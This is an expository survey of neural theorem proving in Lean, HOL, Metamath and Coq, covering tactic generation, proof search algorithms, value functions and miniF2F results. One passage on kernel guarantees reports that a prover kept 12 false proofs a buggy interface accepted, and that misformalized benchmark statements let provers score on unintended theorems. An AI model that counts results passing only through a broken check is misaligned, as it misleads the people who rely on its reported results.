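# Neural theorem proving with language models: generating tactics, searching for proofs and ranking subgoals

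## How a proof is built step by step in a proof assistant

Neural theorem proving uses machine-learned models to find mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The program that checks them is called a proof assistant; examples include Lean, Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath. People write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language that looks more like source code than a textbook, and a small trusted core, the kernel, verifies every step. For decades people used proof assistants mainly to check arguments they had already worked out. Since 2020 researchers have connected language models to them, so that a model writes the steps and the proof assistant accepts or rejects them.

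Much of this work uses Lean. Its community library, Mathlib, holds more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs, according to *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026). Provers cite Mathlib's lemmas in their proofs, and their models learn from the library's proofs.

*LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to divide the work between model and proof assistant. A step prover generates one step, runs it in Lean, reads what remains to be proved, and continues from there. A whole-proof generator writes the complete proof before Lean checks any of it, so its model has to work out what remains to be proved after each line without Lean's feedback.

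### A proof in four tactics

Let n, m and k be natural numbers with n ≤ m. The claim is that n + k ≤ m + k. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, use this as their first example. In Lean 3, the version they worked with (Lean 4 has since replaced it), the proof looks like this, with one name changed:

```
example (n m k : ℕ) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k :=
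begin                          -- one open goal
  induction k,                 -- two open goals
  { exact h },                 -- base case closed
  { rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff,   -- step case simplified
    exact k_ih }               -- step case closed
end
```

The opening line introduces the three numbers, names the hypothesis n ≤ m `h`, and states the claim after the last colon. At `begin` there is one goal. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the hypotheses available for it. The proof state consists of all the goals open at a given point. The commands that follow are called tactics. Each tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with subgoals whose proofs would be enough to prove it.

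`induction k` replaces the goal with two subgoals. The base case is n + 0 ≤ m + 0. The step case is n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), with a new hypothesis, `k_ih`, that n + k ≤ m + k.

`exact h` closes the base case by using `h` as its proof. `h` is about n and m, while the goal is about n + 0 and m + 0, but the two statements match because Lean's definition of addition reduces n + 0 to n and m + 0 to m.

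The tactic `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` rewrites the step case using the library lemma that a + 1 ≤ b + 1 holds exactly when a ≤ b. The goal becomes n + k ≤ m + k, which is identical to the hypothesis `k_ih`. The tactic `exact k_ih` then closes this last goal and completes the proof. The proof works backward from the claim to facts that are already available.

As the tactics run, they build an expression called a proof term. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) describes this process as filling holes. An open goal is a hole, or metavariable, that has no value yet. Lean starts with one hole, which needs a proof of the claim. `induction k` fills it with an expression that contains two smaller holes, `exact h` fills one of these, and later tactics continue until no holes are left.

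The kernel then checks the finished term and does nothing else. The Lean Language Reference explains that a bug in a tactic therefore does not endanger the soundness of Lean as a whole. If the tactic produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it. This check also makes it reasonable to let a language model write tactics, since a bad guess wastes time but should not yield a false theorem.

### One tactic is enough, but every subgoal counts

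The proof could also have started with a tactic other than `induction k`. `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, would close the goal in one step. Another option is `apply le_of_lt`, which replaces the goal with n + k < m + k, because a strict inequality implies the weak one. This subgoal can't be proved, since n may equal m, even though Lean runs the tactic without an error.

So the prover has a free choice among tactics and no choice among the subgoals that a tactic leaves. Computer scientists call this an AND-OR problem: this tactic *or* that one, but this subgoal *and* that one. In symbols, for a goal $g$ and the set of subgoals that tactic $t$ leaves there,

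$$\text{solved}(g) \iff \exists\, t \;\; \forall\, c \in \text{subgoals}(g,t): \; \text{solved}(c).$$

A tactic that leaves no subgoals satisfies the condition automatically, which is how a branch ends. Lample and colleagues also define the opposite case. A goal is invalid if none of its sampled tactics ran, or if each of them leads to at least one invalid subgoal. One hopeless subgoal therefore spoils the tactic that produced it, however easy the others are. (Invalid here is relative to the sample. Some tactic that the model never produced might still work.)

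Lample and colleagues point out that this makes the problem harder than chess or Go in one respect. A weak move in a game need not lose, and the program may learn something from exploring it, but any effort spent searching below n + k < m + k is wasted.

A program can store this structure with each goal as a separate node of the search, or with the whole proof state as one node. Whole states are simpler to handle, and the search is then ordinary path-finding towards a state with no goals. But a Lean tactic usually acts only on the first goal in the list, so the search can't work on the last goal until it has proved all the others. Kripner and colleagues give the example of the theorem that nm = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. Splitting on whether each number is zero gives four goals, and a search that stores them separately can work on them in any order or in parallel. It can also reuse a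 goal's proof if the same goal turns up elsewhere.

### Goals that share a hole

Storing goals separately fails when two goals contain the same metavariable. For example, a user can apply transitivity (a ≤ c follows from a ≤ b and b ≤ c) to the goal 2 ≤ 5. The goal doesn't determine the middle number, so Lean represents it with a metavariable, ?z, and returns the goals 2 ≤ ?z and ?z ≤ 5, plus the task of choosing ?z.

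Suppose one branch of the search proves 2 ≤ ?z by setting ?z to 7, while another proves ?z ≤ 5 by setting ?z to 0. These proofs can't be combined to prove the theorem because they use different values of ?z. If the prover sets ?z to 3 first, the goals become 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5, which are independent. *Pantograph* (2024), which presents an interface for driving Lean from other programs, calls this dependence metavariable coupling. Existence claims also produce it, because showing that some x has a property requires both an x and a proof that this x has it, as in an example from *Nazrin* (2026).

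Systems differ in how they handle coupled goals, which share a metavariable (a placeholder for a term not yet chosen). Lample and colleagues check the proof state and split it only where the goals share no metavariables. LeanTree keeps coupled goals together in one node until the shared metavariable is assigned. Pantograph reports which goals depend on each other and lets the user decide how to handle them.

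### Drawing tactics from a language model

A Lean goal has no finite list of possible moves, unlike a chess position, because many tactics take arguments and an argument can be an arbitrary expression. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, mention the claim that some real number x satisfies x + 3 = 0. A direct proof supplies −3 or an equivalent expression such as (1 − 7)/2, but a prover could also try −4, which fails. Because a prover cannot try every possibility, it samples a few candidates from a probability distribution over text.

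A language model provides that distribution. It reads the proof state as text and treats a tactic as a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives every token a probability, given the proof state and the tokens so far. The probability of a tactic $t = (t_1, \dots, t_L)$ in proof state $s$ is the product

$$P(t \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(t_i \mid s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

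To sample a tactic, the program draws one token at a time, appending each to the text so far, until it draws the end marker. The tactic's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model split `exact k_ih` into three tokens, counting the end marker, and gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the tactic would have probability 0.36. Every factor is at most 1, so long tactics tend to score lower than short ones, which matters when a search ranks its options by these probabilities.

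A model that chooses the next tactic is called a policy. It learns from pairs of a proof state and the tactic a person wrote for that state. Han and colleagues extracted about 128,000 such pairs from Mathlib and Lean's core library.

### The search loop

Almost every step prover runs some version of the same loop, and Han and colleagues give a clean generic form of it:

1. Select the open node with the best score.
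2. Sample several tactics for it from the policy.
3. Run each tactic in the proof assistant.
4. Store the resulting nodes, with scores, in a queue.

One pass through the loop is called an expansion. A best-first search always expands the node with the best score, and systems differ mainly in where the scores come from. The loop ends when a proof is complete, the queue is empty, or a limit is reached. Han and colleagues allowed 512 expansions, 5 seconds per tactic and 600 seconds per theorem. Sampling from their model took about a second per expansion, so 512 expansions would have used most of the 600 seconds, not counting Lean's running time.

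In the induction example, the queue starts with only the original goal. Suppose the policy returns `exact h`, `induction k`, `apply le_of_lt` and a second `induction k`. Lean rejects `exact h` because `h` proves a different statement. The first `induction k` adds a node with the pair of induction subgoals, and `apply le_of_lt` adds one with the unprovable strict inequality. The second `induction k` adds no new node. Progress now depends on which of the two nodes the search expands next.

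Filtering and ranking are the two ways to influence the search. Filtering discards candidate tactics after they are sampled but before Lean runs them, which saves time, or discards the resulting subgoals before they are stored, which keeps the queue small. Ranking determines which of the remaining candidates the search selects first. Ranking a necessary step too low delays the proof, perhaps past the time limit, but filtering that step out prevents the search from ever finding that proof. Ranking can also have the same effect as filtering. Han and colleagues stop adding nodes once their queue holds more than 16, so a node with a low enough rank may never get in.

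Some filters need almost no compute. When several tactics lead to the same subgoals, Lample and colleagues keep only one, which in Lean is the fastest. Kripner and Straka discard any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the path above it, since a proof found after returning to that goal would also work from its first occurrence. In a representative run, this removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics. Duplicate samples had reduced the number of candidate tactics at 32% of their nodes, so they also limited how often the same first token could occur. This limit improved results on a validation set by 2.0 percentage points at a very small search budget. None of these filters checks whether a subgoal is provable, which a filter would have to do to remove n + k < m + k from the queue.

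### Problems, attempts and budgets

The usual test for these provers is miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition and undergraduate problems, split evenly between validation and testing. It began with versions for Lean 3, Metamath, Isabelle and HOL Light. Other researchers later ported it to Lean 4 and corrected some statements, so two miniF2F results may not refer to exactly the same problems.

Researchers usually report a prover's results as pass@k, the share of problems it solves when given k independent attempts at each. A prover that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt has a $1 - (1-p)^k$ chance of solving it within $k$ attempts. At $p = 0.05$, that chance is 5% with one attempt and about 96% with 64, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing k.

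Nor does k measure the same thing for every system. For a step prover one attempt is an entire search: Lample and colleagues compute pass@k by running k of them. For a whole-proof generator one attempt is one piece of text. A fairer figure for step provers is the tactic budget:

$$\text{tactic budget} = \text{attempts} \times \text{tactics per expansion} \times \text{expansions per attempt}.$$

A step prover with 64 attempts per problem, 500 expansions per attempt and 32 tactics per expansion may sample up to 1,024,000 tactics for one problem, while a whole-proof generator with 64 attempts writes 64 proofs. The tactic budget is a maximum, because a search stops early when it succeeds. It also doesn't account for the size of the model or the time Lean needs, so two provers with the same budget can still use very different amounts of compute.

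### What the kernel guarantees

When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the file contains or imports. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also recommends printing the list of axioms the proof depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but any use of `sorry`, Lean's keyword for a missing proof, adds another to the list. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and advises stricter checks for both.

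An interface that Kripner and colleagues built on did not originally pass the results of tactics to the kernel, and their prover found 12 incorrect miniF2F proofs that the interface accepted. Nobody had designed the prover to exploit this gap, but a search that tries thousands of tactics and keeps whatever the interface accepts will also keep tactics accepted by mistake.

The kernel can itself contain bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes one, fixed that July, that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), Lean's developers fixed three more bugs in September that allowed false proofs, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI after he used the company's internal models. Those three needed specially constructed input, which ordinary tactics for a competition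 problem are unlikely to produce. Independent checkers help, but one of them also had one of the September bugs.

No checker can verify that a formal statement matches what its author meant. The existence example from *Nazrin* requires a natural number x with x − 2 = 0. A reader would answer 2, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 2 equals 0 and a prover may answer x = 0. The kernel will correctly accept that proof, because the formal statement is true of 0. If whoever writes a benchmark problem overlooks a convention like this one, a prover can earn full credit for proving an unintended theorem.

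## Symbolic provers and early neural tactic predictors

Computers searched for formal proofs for decades before language models could write tactics. The classic provers are purely symbolic, and people wrote their inference rules and search heuristics by hand. From about 2016, researchers also trained small models to choose proof steps.

### Deriving consequences until a contradiction appears

E and Vampire are provers for first-order logic, which can quantify over objects such as numbers but not over properties or functions. They assume that the claim is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. They store everything as clauses, which are lists of possibly negated statements of which at least one must hold. An empty clause cannot hold, so deriving one completes the proof.

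Goertzel, Jakubův and colleagues (2018), in *ProofWatch*, describe the loop that such provers share. The prover keeps one set of processed clauses and one set of unprocessed clauses, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick an unprocessed clause, called the given clause.
2. Combine it with the processed clauses in every way the inference rules allow.
3. Move it to the processed set and add the new consequences to the unprocessed set.

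Suppose a prover must show that a ≤ c, given a ≤ b and b ≤ c. It starts with these two facts, the negated claim, and transitivity written as a clause: "x ≤ y is false, or y ≤ z is false, or x ≤ z". Combining transitivity with a ≤ b gives "b ≤ z is false, or a ≤ z". Adding b ≤ c gives a ≤ c, which contradicts the negated claim. But transitivity and a ≤ b also give "x ≤ a is false, or x ≤ b", which is true but useless here, and in a real problem such useless clauses accumulate quickly.

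The choice of given clause therefore matters most. Provers usually prefer clauses with few symbols, and sometimes take the oldest one so that they eventually reach every clause. Even so, most of the clauses they pick do not appear in the final proof, according to Goertzel and colleagues.

A learned guide could help, but it needs a description of the search so far. A proof assistant can provide a short list of goals, whereas E has two large, growing sets of clauses, with nothing to indicate which ones matter. Earlier learned guides for E mostly ignored these sets and relied on the original conjecture, which stays the same throughout the search. Goertzel and colleagues instead loaded earlier proofs into E and tracked what fraction of each proof's clauses the new search had already matched. These fractions summarise the search compactly as it proceeds, and E can use them to favour clauses from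 the earlier proofs nearest completion. Matching against many clauses is slow. With more than 100,000 loaded, E processed only six given clauses per second, so the experiments used smaller selections.

### Hammers and Aesop

A hammer connects a proof assistant to provers like these. Sledgehammer does this for Isabelle, using first-order provers and SMT solvers, which combine logic with built-in procedures for arithmetic and other theories. *TacticToe* (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2018) describes a hammer for HOL4, another proof assistant. This hammer selects 128 library theorems that look relevant to the goal, translates them and the goal into first-order logic, and runs E. If E finds a proof, the hammer passes the theorems E used to Metis, a smaller prover inside HOL4, which tries to prove the goal again in a form that the kernel can check. This worked for 95% of E's proofs.

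A hammer either closes a goal or returns nothing, so it leaves no subgoals for a search to continue from. It also handles induction poorly, since induction applies to every property of the natural numbers and so can't be stated as a single first-order formula. Later systems let a language model call a hammer for the routine parts of a proof.

Aesop searches inside Lean and needs no translation. Its users register tactics as rules, and it can try only those tactics. They mark some rules as safe, which Aesop applies without reconsidering, and give each of the others an estimated chance of success. Aesop multiplies these estimates along the path to a goal and expands the goal with the highest product, so users supply the numbers that a policy would otherwise provide. This works well in narrow areas where a few rules cover most cases. Mathlib's solvers for continuity and measurability use Aesop,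 as *Small Scale Reflection for the Working Lean User* (2024) notes.

### TacticToe: reusing tactics from similar goals

TacticToe takes its tactics from the human proofs in HOL4's library. Gauthier and colleagues recorded each tactic in these proofs together with the goal it acted on. For a new goal, TacticToe finds the most similar recorded goals and tries their tactics in order of similarity. Goals are similar if they share symbols and subexpressions, and rare ones count far more than common ones. The method is nearest-neighbour search, with no neural network, and is fast enough to make hundreds of predictions per second.

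TacticToe turns the ranking into probabilities by giving the tactic at position $i$, counting from zero, a probability of $c(1-c)^i$. With $c = 0.5$, the first three tactics get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. TacticToe then runs Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly walks down the tree from the original goal, balancing promising branches against ones it has rarely tried. To value a list of subgoals, TacticToe finds the ten most similar lists in its records and counts how many came from a tactic that had won a comparison with other tactics.

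The basic version of TacticToe proved 156 of 273 test theorems. Replacing the theorems that a recorded tactic cites with 16 predicted for the current goal raised this to 199. Evaluating subgoals added 4 more, and trying Metis first on every goal added another 13. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the small gain from evaluating subgoals to their simple predictor. *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search* (2021) reports that a neural network trained to estimate whether a goal is provable increased TacticToe's success rate, which supports this explanation.

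TacticToe proved 66.4% of 7,164 library theorems and E proved 34.5%, with 60 seconds for each theorem and only earlier proofs to learn from. The gap was largest where proofs need induction. TacticToe proved 79.5% of the theorems about lists and E proved 26.5%, while their results on real numbers were nearly equal, at 74.0% and 72.0%.

### DeepHOL: ranking a fixed set of tactics

*HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training environment built around HOL Light. Its neural prover, DeepHOL, uses one network to score each of 41 tactics and every library theorem that a tactic might use. DeepHOL runs the highest-scoring tactics until enough succeed or too many fail.

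DeepHOL searches breadth-first, expanding every unexpanded goal in each round, so the network ranks tactics but does not choose which goal to expand next. When two tactics produce the same subgoal, DeepHOL stores it once, and a proof found on one branch also applies to the other. Without this sharing, the search could rewrite an expression back and forth forever with the same equation.

DeepHOL proved 32.7% of 3,225 validation theorems after learning from human proofs, and 38.9% after also training on proofs it had found. HOL Light's built-in first-order prover proved 9.2% when the network chose theorems for it to use. The network was severely restricted because it received a goal's conclusion without its hypotheses. In the induction example of the previous section, it would have received n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1) but not the induction hypothesis that proves it.

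### Holophrasm: one network for each decision

Metamath has a single rule, substitution. To take a step, a prover picks a known theorem and replaces its variables with expressions so that the conclusion matches the goal. The theorem's hypotheses become the subgoals. Matching determines only the variables that appear in the conclusion, and the prover must choose the rest. For example, to prove B from "A" and "A implies B", it must choose A.

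*Holophrasm* (Whalen, 2016) uses a separate network for each part of this problem. A relevance network picks the theorem, a generative network writes expressions for the undetermined variables, and a payoff network estimates whether a goal is provable. The payoff network learned from steps in human proofs as positive examples and wrong steps proposed by the other two networks as negative ones. It classified 77.6% of test goals correctly, compared with 62.1% for always answering "unprovable".

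From goal $a$, the search follows the step $b$ with the highest value of

$$Q(b) + \frac{\beta\,P(b)}{N(b)} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log N(a)}{N(b)}},$$

where $Q(b)$ is the step's average payoff so far, $P(b)$ is its score from the relevance and generative networks, $N$ counts visits, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The first term rewards steps that have gone well, the second favours the networks' suggestions early on, and the third favours neglected steps. If a step leaves several subgoals, its payoff is that of its least promising unproved subgoal, and the search works on that one next. This suits a problem in which one hopeless subgoal spoils the whole step.

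Holophrasm proved 388 of 2,720 test theorems, or 14.3%. In *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, Wang and Deng (2020) reimplemented it on graphics processors, and it proved 557, an increase they attributed to speed. To address the shortage of training data, they also built MetaGen-IL, a generator that combines known theorems into new ones, with proofs, and learns from human proofs which combinations people tend to make. Adding ten million of these synthetic theorems to Holophrasm's training data raised the total to 600, or 22.06%. The faster implementation therefore led to about four times as many additional proofs as the synthetic data did. GPT-f, the first prover in this line to use a large pretrained language model, reached 29.22%, apparently on a different version of the library.

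### Proverbot9001: dropping states that are no easier

In *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues (2020) presented Proverbot9001, a prover for software verification in Coq (since renamed Rocq). They tested it on theorems from CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. One network predicts a tactic and another predicts its argument. The search is depth-first and tries three candidates per state, to a depth of six.

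Its most useful idea here is a filter that needs no learning. Proverbot9001 abandons a proof state $\sigma_1$ if it is at least as hard as an earlier state $\sigma_2$ on the same path:

$$\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \iff \forall g_2 \in \sigma_2 \;\; \exists g_1 \in \sigma_1 : \; \text{claim}(g_1) = \text{claim}(g_2) \text{ and } \text{hyps}(g_1) \subseteq \text{hyps}(g_2).$$

The rule applies when every old goal is still there, with the same hypotheses or fewer. A proof of the new state would then also prove the old one, so the tactics in between made no progress. The rule detects loops, lost hypotheses and added goals. It can't detect the unprovable n + k < m + k, because that goal differs from the original.

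Proverbot9001 takes a second, less safe shortcut when it backtracks, never looking for a different proof of a subgoal it has already proved. If another goal shares a metavariable with that subgoal, the first proof may have given the metavariable the wrong value, although Sanchez-Stern and colleagues had not found this to be a problem in practice.

Proverbot9001 proved 97 of 501 test theorems (19%) by itself and 138 (28%) together with CoqHammer. CoqHammer alone proved about 7%, so the two complement each other well.

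### Where a new term could come from

*TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) trained a prover in HOL4 without any human proofs. The prover also learned to score goals, and it chose which proof state to return to by adding up the scores of the goals in each state. It proved 132 of 268 test theorems, while a combination of hammers proved 112. The comparison somewhat favours TacticZero, because all the theorems came from a set already known to be provable with its tactics.

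Like the other learned provers, TacticZero has little or no ability to generate a mathematical expression that does not already appear in its input.

| System | Search | Expressions it can supply to a tactic |
|---|---|---|
| TacticToe | Monte Carlo tree search | those inside recorded tactics |
| DeepHOL | breadth-first | none, only names of theorems |
| Holophrasm | variant of Monte Carlo tree search | new ones, up to 75 tokens in total per step |
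| Proverbot9001 | depth-first | one token from the goal |
| TacticZero | learned choice of state | a variable from the goal |

A copied expression can fit a new goal by luck. In one TacticToe proof that Gauthier and colleagues print, a tactic supplies x − n as the number whose existence the goal asserts. TacticToe changes only the theorems that a tactic cites, so this expression must have come from an older proof. Holophrasm is the exception, since its generative network composes expressions from existing symbols. But with 20 candidates per step, it produced the expressions from the human proof only 57.5% of the time, and it had learned only from Metamath's library.

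Solving a competition problem often depends on an expression that does not appear in the problem. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) gives the example that a² + b² = 2 implies ab ≤ 1. Lean's tactic for nonlinear inequalities, `nlinarith`, fails on it unaided but succeeds with the hint that the squares of a, b and a − b are non-negative, because (a − b)² ≥ 0 means that 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2. DeepHOL's method could select the theorem that squares are non-negative, but could not apply it to a − b, which is not in the problem.

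### Symbolic search on miniF2F

Zheng and colleagues tested Lean's tactics without any learning. Lean 3's `tidy`, which tries a fixed list of simple tactics, solved 13 of the 244 test problems. They then ran a best-first search over a similar list, adding `nlinarith`, `linarith`, `norm_num` for numerical calculation and `ring_nf` for algebraic simplification. The search tried all 17 tactics at every expansion and was limited to 128 queued states and a depth of 8. A state's priority depended only on the tactic that produced it.

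The search solved 23 problems with one expansion, 41 with four and 44, or 18.0%, with eight. It solved no more when allowed 128. It had run out of useful tactics to try, and the depth limit was probably not the cause, since the proofs averaged 1.8 tactics. Among the problems from MATH, a collection graded by difficulty, it solved 13 of the 25 easiest and 3 of the 30 hardest.

*Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) reports how much symbolic methods have improved, using a Lean 4 prover called ViaLean, and collects other results for comparison.

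| Symbolic system | miniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Sledgehammer (Isabelle) | 10.4% |
| Best-first search over 17 tactics (Lean 3) | 18.0% |
| `grind`, a single automated tactic (Lean 4) | 32.4% |
| Dafny, a verifier that uses an SMT solver | 38.9% |
| ViaLean (Lean 4) | 50.0% |

ViaLean solved 122 problems with one attempt at each. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model that writes whole proofs, solved the same share with 32 attempts per problem.

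ViaLean sorts possible steps into nine families, such as rewriting, contradiction and case analysis. It takes candidates from each family in turn so that rewriting, which often offers dozens of options, doesn't crowd out the rest. Like DeepHOL, ViaLean stores identical goals only once. It also records what has already failed on each one. Before committing to a step, it can explore a few steps ahead, save the results and undo those steps. Mathlib's automated tactics then try to close the remaining goals.

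A formula written by hand scores the steps it previews. For a goal of estimated difficulty $c_p$ and a step that leaves $m$ subgoals of average difficulty $\bar{c}$, the score is, apart from a safeguard against tiny denominators,

$$V = \frac{c_p}{c_p + \bar{c} + 0.2\,(m-1)}.$$

Easier subgoals raise the score and additional ones lower it. Averaging the difficulties is questionable, because two subgoals of difficulty 1 score the same as one of 0.1 and one of 1.9, even though the harder one could make the proof fail. Holophrasm avoids this by taking the worst subgoal instead.

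It is hard to say how much of the rise from 18% to 50% comes from better search. Xu reports a score only for the complete system and does not state the time limit. Lean's tactics have also improved since 2021, as the result for `grind` suggests. ViaLean still builds terms mainly by combining hypotheses it already has. It leaves larger steps, such as finding a helpful lemma or an unexpected witness, to an optional language model, which Xu switched off for this test.

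## GPT-f: tactics written as text and goals queued by probability

Most of the early neural provers could choose a theorem but could not write a new expression to use with it. Polu and Sutskever (2020) suspected in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* that this was the main weakness of automated provers compared with humans, and that language models might fix it. Their prover, OpenAI's GPT-f, works in Metamath, where a step consists of a known theorem and the expressions to substitute for its variables. GPT-f uses a single transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, for the jobs that Holophrasm split among three networks.

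Metamath suited a first experiment because a goal and the list of earlier theorems give the model all the context it needs. Its library also supplied about three million proof steps from 38,000 proofs. But the steps are tiny. The proofs Polu and Sutskever generated for sums of 18-digit numbers averaged 94 steps, whereas a system with higher-level tactics usually needs one.

### A proof step as a line of text

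Each training example is a line of text containing, in order, the word GOAL, a goal, the word PROOFSTEP, the step the library's proof takes from that goal, and an end marker. To get a step for a new goal, the program gives the model the word GOAL, the new goal and the word PROOFSTEP, and the model continues the text until it produces the end marker.

The paper's example is 3 + 2 = 5. Metamath defines 5 as 4 + 1, so a proof can go through 4 + 1 with a form of transitivity: if A = B and C = B, then A = C. With the punctuation simplified, the training text looks like this:

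```
GOAL       (3 + 2) = 5
PROOFSTEP  from A = B and C = B, infer A = C
           A: (3 + 2)     B: (4 + 1)     C: 5
```

Matching A = C with the goal determines A and C, but the model has to supply 4 + 1 for B. The subgoals are 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1, which is the definition of 5. The library's own proof, *3p2e5* in the Metamath Proof Explorer (2004), establishes the first by showing that both sides equal (3 + 1) + 1.

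The model could also have written 7 for B. Metamath would accept that step, because transitivity holds for any B, and the search would be left with the false subgoals 3 + 2 = 7 and 5 = 7.

GPT-f writes out the theorem's statement instead of its name, so it can produce a "theorem" that isn't in the library. Polu (2020) explained in *GPT-f paper*, a discussion with users of Lean, that the checker rejects such steps. The team was experimenting with treating the invented theorem as another subgoal to prove instead of rejecting the step.

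Some of the expressions GPT-f wrote did not appear in the problem. One theorem states that if n and (n + 1)/2 are natural numbers, then n = 2m + 1 for some natural number m. GPT-f's first step introduced (n − 1)/2, which is the required m. In another proof, it had to show that n − m is a natural number, and it introduced the condition that n − m is an integer and at least 0. Polu and Sutskever attribute this step to memorization, since a library theorem states that the two are equivalent.

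### Queueing goals by the probability of the path

GPT-f uses the search loop described in the first section, sampling 32 tactics at each expansion. An attempt ends after 128 expansions, and most experiments allow four attempts per theorem, for a budget of 16,384 tactics per theorem.

The first version orders the queue by cumulative log-probability. If the tactics $t_1, \dots, t_d$ lead from the original goal $g_0$ through $g_1, g_2, \dots$ to the goal $g_d$, its score is

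$$S(g_d) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log P(t_i \mid g_{i-1}).$$

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this ranks goals by the probability that the model would write all of those tactics in turn. The original goal scores 0 and every tactic lowers the score. The search expands the goal with the highest score, the one closest to zero. (Polu and Sutskever write that deeper goals have a "higher" cumulative log-probability and that the search picks the minimum. That is correct if the score is a cost, $-S$.)

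Suppose the search reaches one goal through three tactics, each with a probability of 0.5, and another through a single tactic with a probability of 0.2. With natural logarithms, the first goal scores 3 × log 0.5 = −2.08 and the second scores log 0.2 = −1.61. The search expands the second goal first because its score is higher, even though its one tactic had a lower probability than any of the other three.

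This pushes the search towards breadth. Polu and Sutskever warn that sampling too many tactics per goal can therefore hurt performance, presumably because the search expands a larger number of shallow goals before it reaches deep ones. Long tactics also rank lower, and some later provers normalise for length. Subgoals left by the same tactic share a score, so the search expands all of them before any of their descendants.

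The score also does not directly indicate whether a goal can be proved. In the induction example from the first section, suppose the policy assigns a probability of 0.3 to `apply le_of_lt` and 0.2 to `induction k`. The search will then expand the unprovable strict inequality first, because its score is −1.20 and the induction's is −1.61. It will also expand any descendants of the inequality with scores above −1.61 before it turns to the induction.

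### Predicting whether a goal will be proved

To rank goals by their prospects, Polu and Sutskever trained the same model on a second kind of text: GOAL, a goal, the word OUTCOME, and then P if an earlier search had proved the goal or N if it had not. They call this the outcome objective. It needs no separate network, because the probability that the model assigns to P as the next token serves as the estimate. Call this $f(g)$. Since a tactic is useful only if all its subgoals can be proved, the value of a goal is the product over the goal and its siblings:

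$$V(g) = \prod_{g' \in \text{siblings}(g)} f(g').$$

If a tactic leaves three subgoals with estimates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, each subgoal's value is the product of the three, 0.162. A single subgoal with an estimate of 0.5, left by another tactic, goes ahead of them in the queue. Holophrasm used the lowest estimate instead, which would be 0.2 for the three subgoals. The product also penalises tactics that leave many subgoals. Ten subgoals with estimates of 0.9, for example, each get a value of only 0.35.

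This formula has two weaknesses. It multiplies the estimates as if they were independent, and it considers only the goals left by the most recent tactic. A goal can therefore have a value of 0.99 while a sibling of its parent is hopeless, and proving the goal then achieves nothing. HyperTree Proof Search, covered below, addresses this by passing values back up the tree.

The labels come from GPT-f's own searches, so a provable goal can also be labeled N if the search ran out of expansions before reaching it. The model therefore learns to predict what its search will prove, which isn't quite the same as what is provable.

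Polu and Sutskever first have GPT-f search for proofs of the training theorems, ranking goals by log-probability. They then retrain the model on the proofs it found and on the labelled goals, search again with the new values, and retrain once more. According to Polu, one search pass over the training theorems took about 20,000 GPU-hours, while training the model took 500 to 1,000. Overfitting did serious damage, and Polu and Sutskever suspect that an overfitted model rates goals from the training set too highly and explores less.

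To separate the effect of the learned value function from that of the extra training data, they also retrained only the policy and kept ranking goals by log-probability. The results are for about 1,000 validation theorems, with four attempts at each.

| Model | Before retraining | Policy only, two rounds | Policy and value, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 34.79% | 38.34% | 40.70% |
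| 700 million parameters | 42.56% | 43.15% | 47.21% |

For the larger model, retraining on found proofs helped very little without the learned value function, which added about 4.1 points. The paper's summary lists the value function's gain as 4.6 points because it compares against the model before any retraining.

Even the 4.1 points may not all come from better ranking. In the second round, the value-guided search could have found different proofs to train on, and learning to predict outcomes might also have improved the model's tactics. Polu and Sutskever don't report a test that keeps the trained model fixed and changes only the order of the queue.

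### From 21% to 56%

The final system proved 56.22% of theorems in the held-out test set. Polu and Sutskever give 21.16% for the previous best system, MetaGen-IL, and consider the numbers directly comparable. Wang and Deng, who built MetaGen-IL, were less sure, because the two systems' libraries and time limits may have differed. The 22.06% in the previous section is Wang and Deng's own final figure, and the 29.22% there for GPT-f is for its smallest model without pretraining.

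The validation results show where the improvement came from. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Change to GPT-f | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, no pretraining | 28.96% |
| 700 million parameters | 31.58% |
| Pretraining on web text, code and mathematics | 42.56% |
| Two rounds of retraining with a learned value | 47.21% |
| 32 attempts of 256 expansions, instead of 4 of 128 | 56.50% |

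Pretraining gave the largest gain, 11 points. Most of that came from ordinary web text, which took the 700-million-parameter model to 39.61% without the additional code and mathematics. The gain is unlikely to come from copied proofs, since Han and colleagues later found no typical Metamath expressions when they searched similar web and code datasets. Polu and Sutskever suggest that the model picks up features useful for formal reasoning, many of them probably shallow. Enlarging the model to 1.5 billion parameters didn't help.

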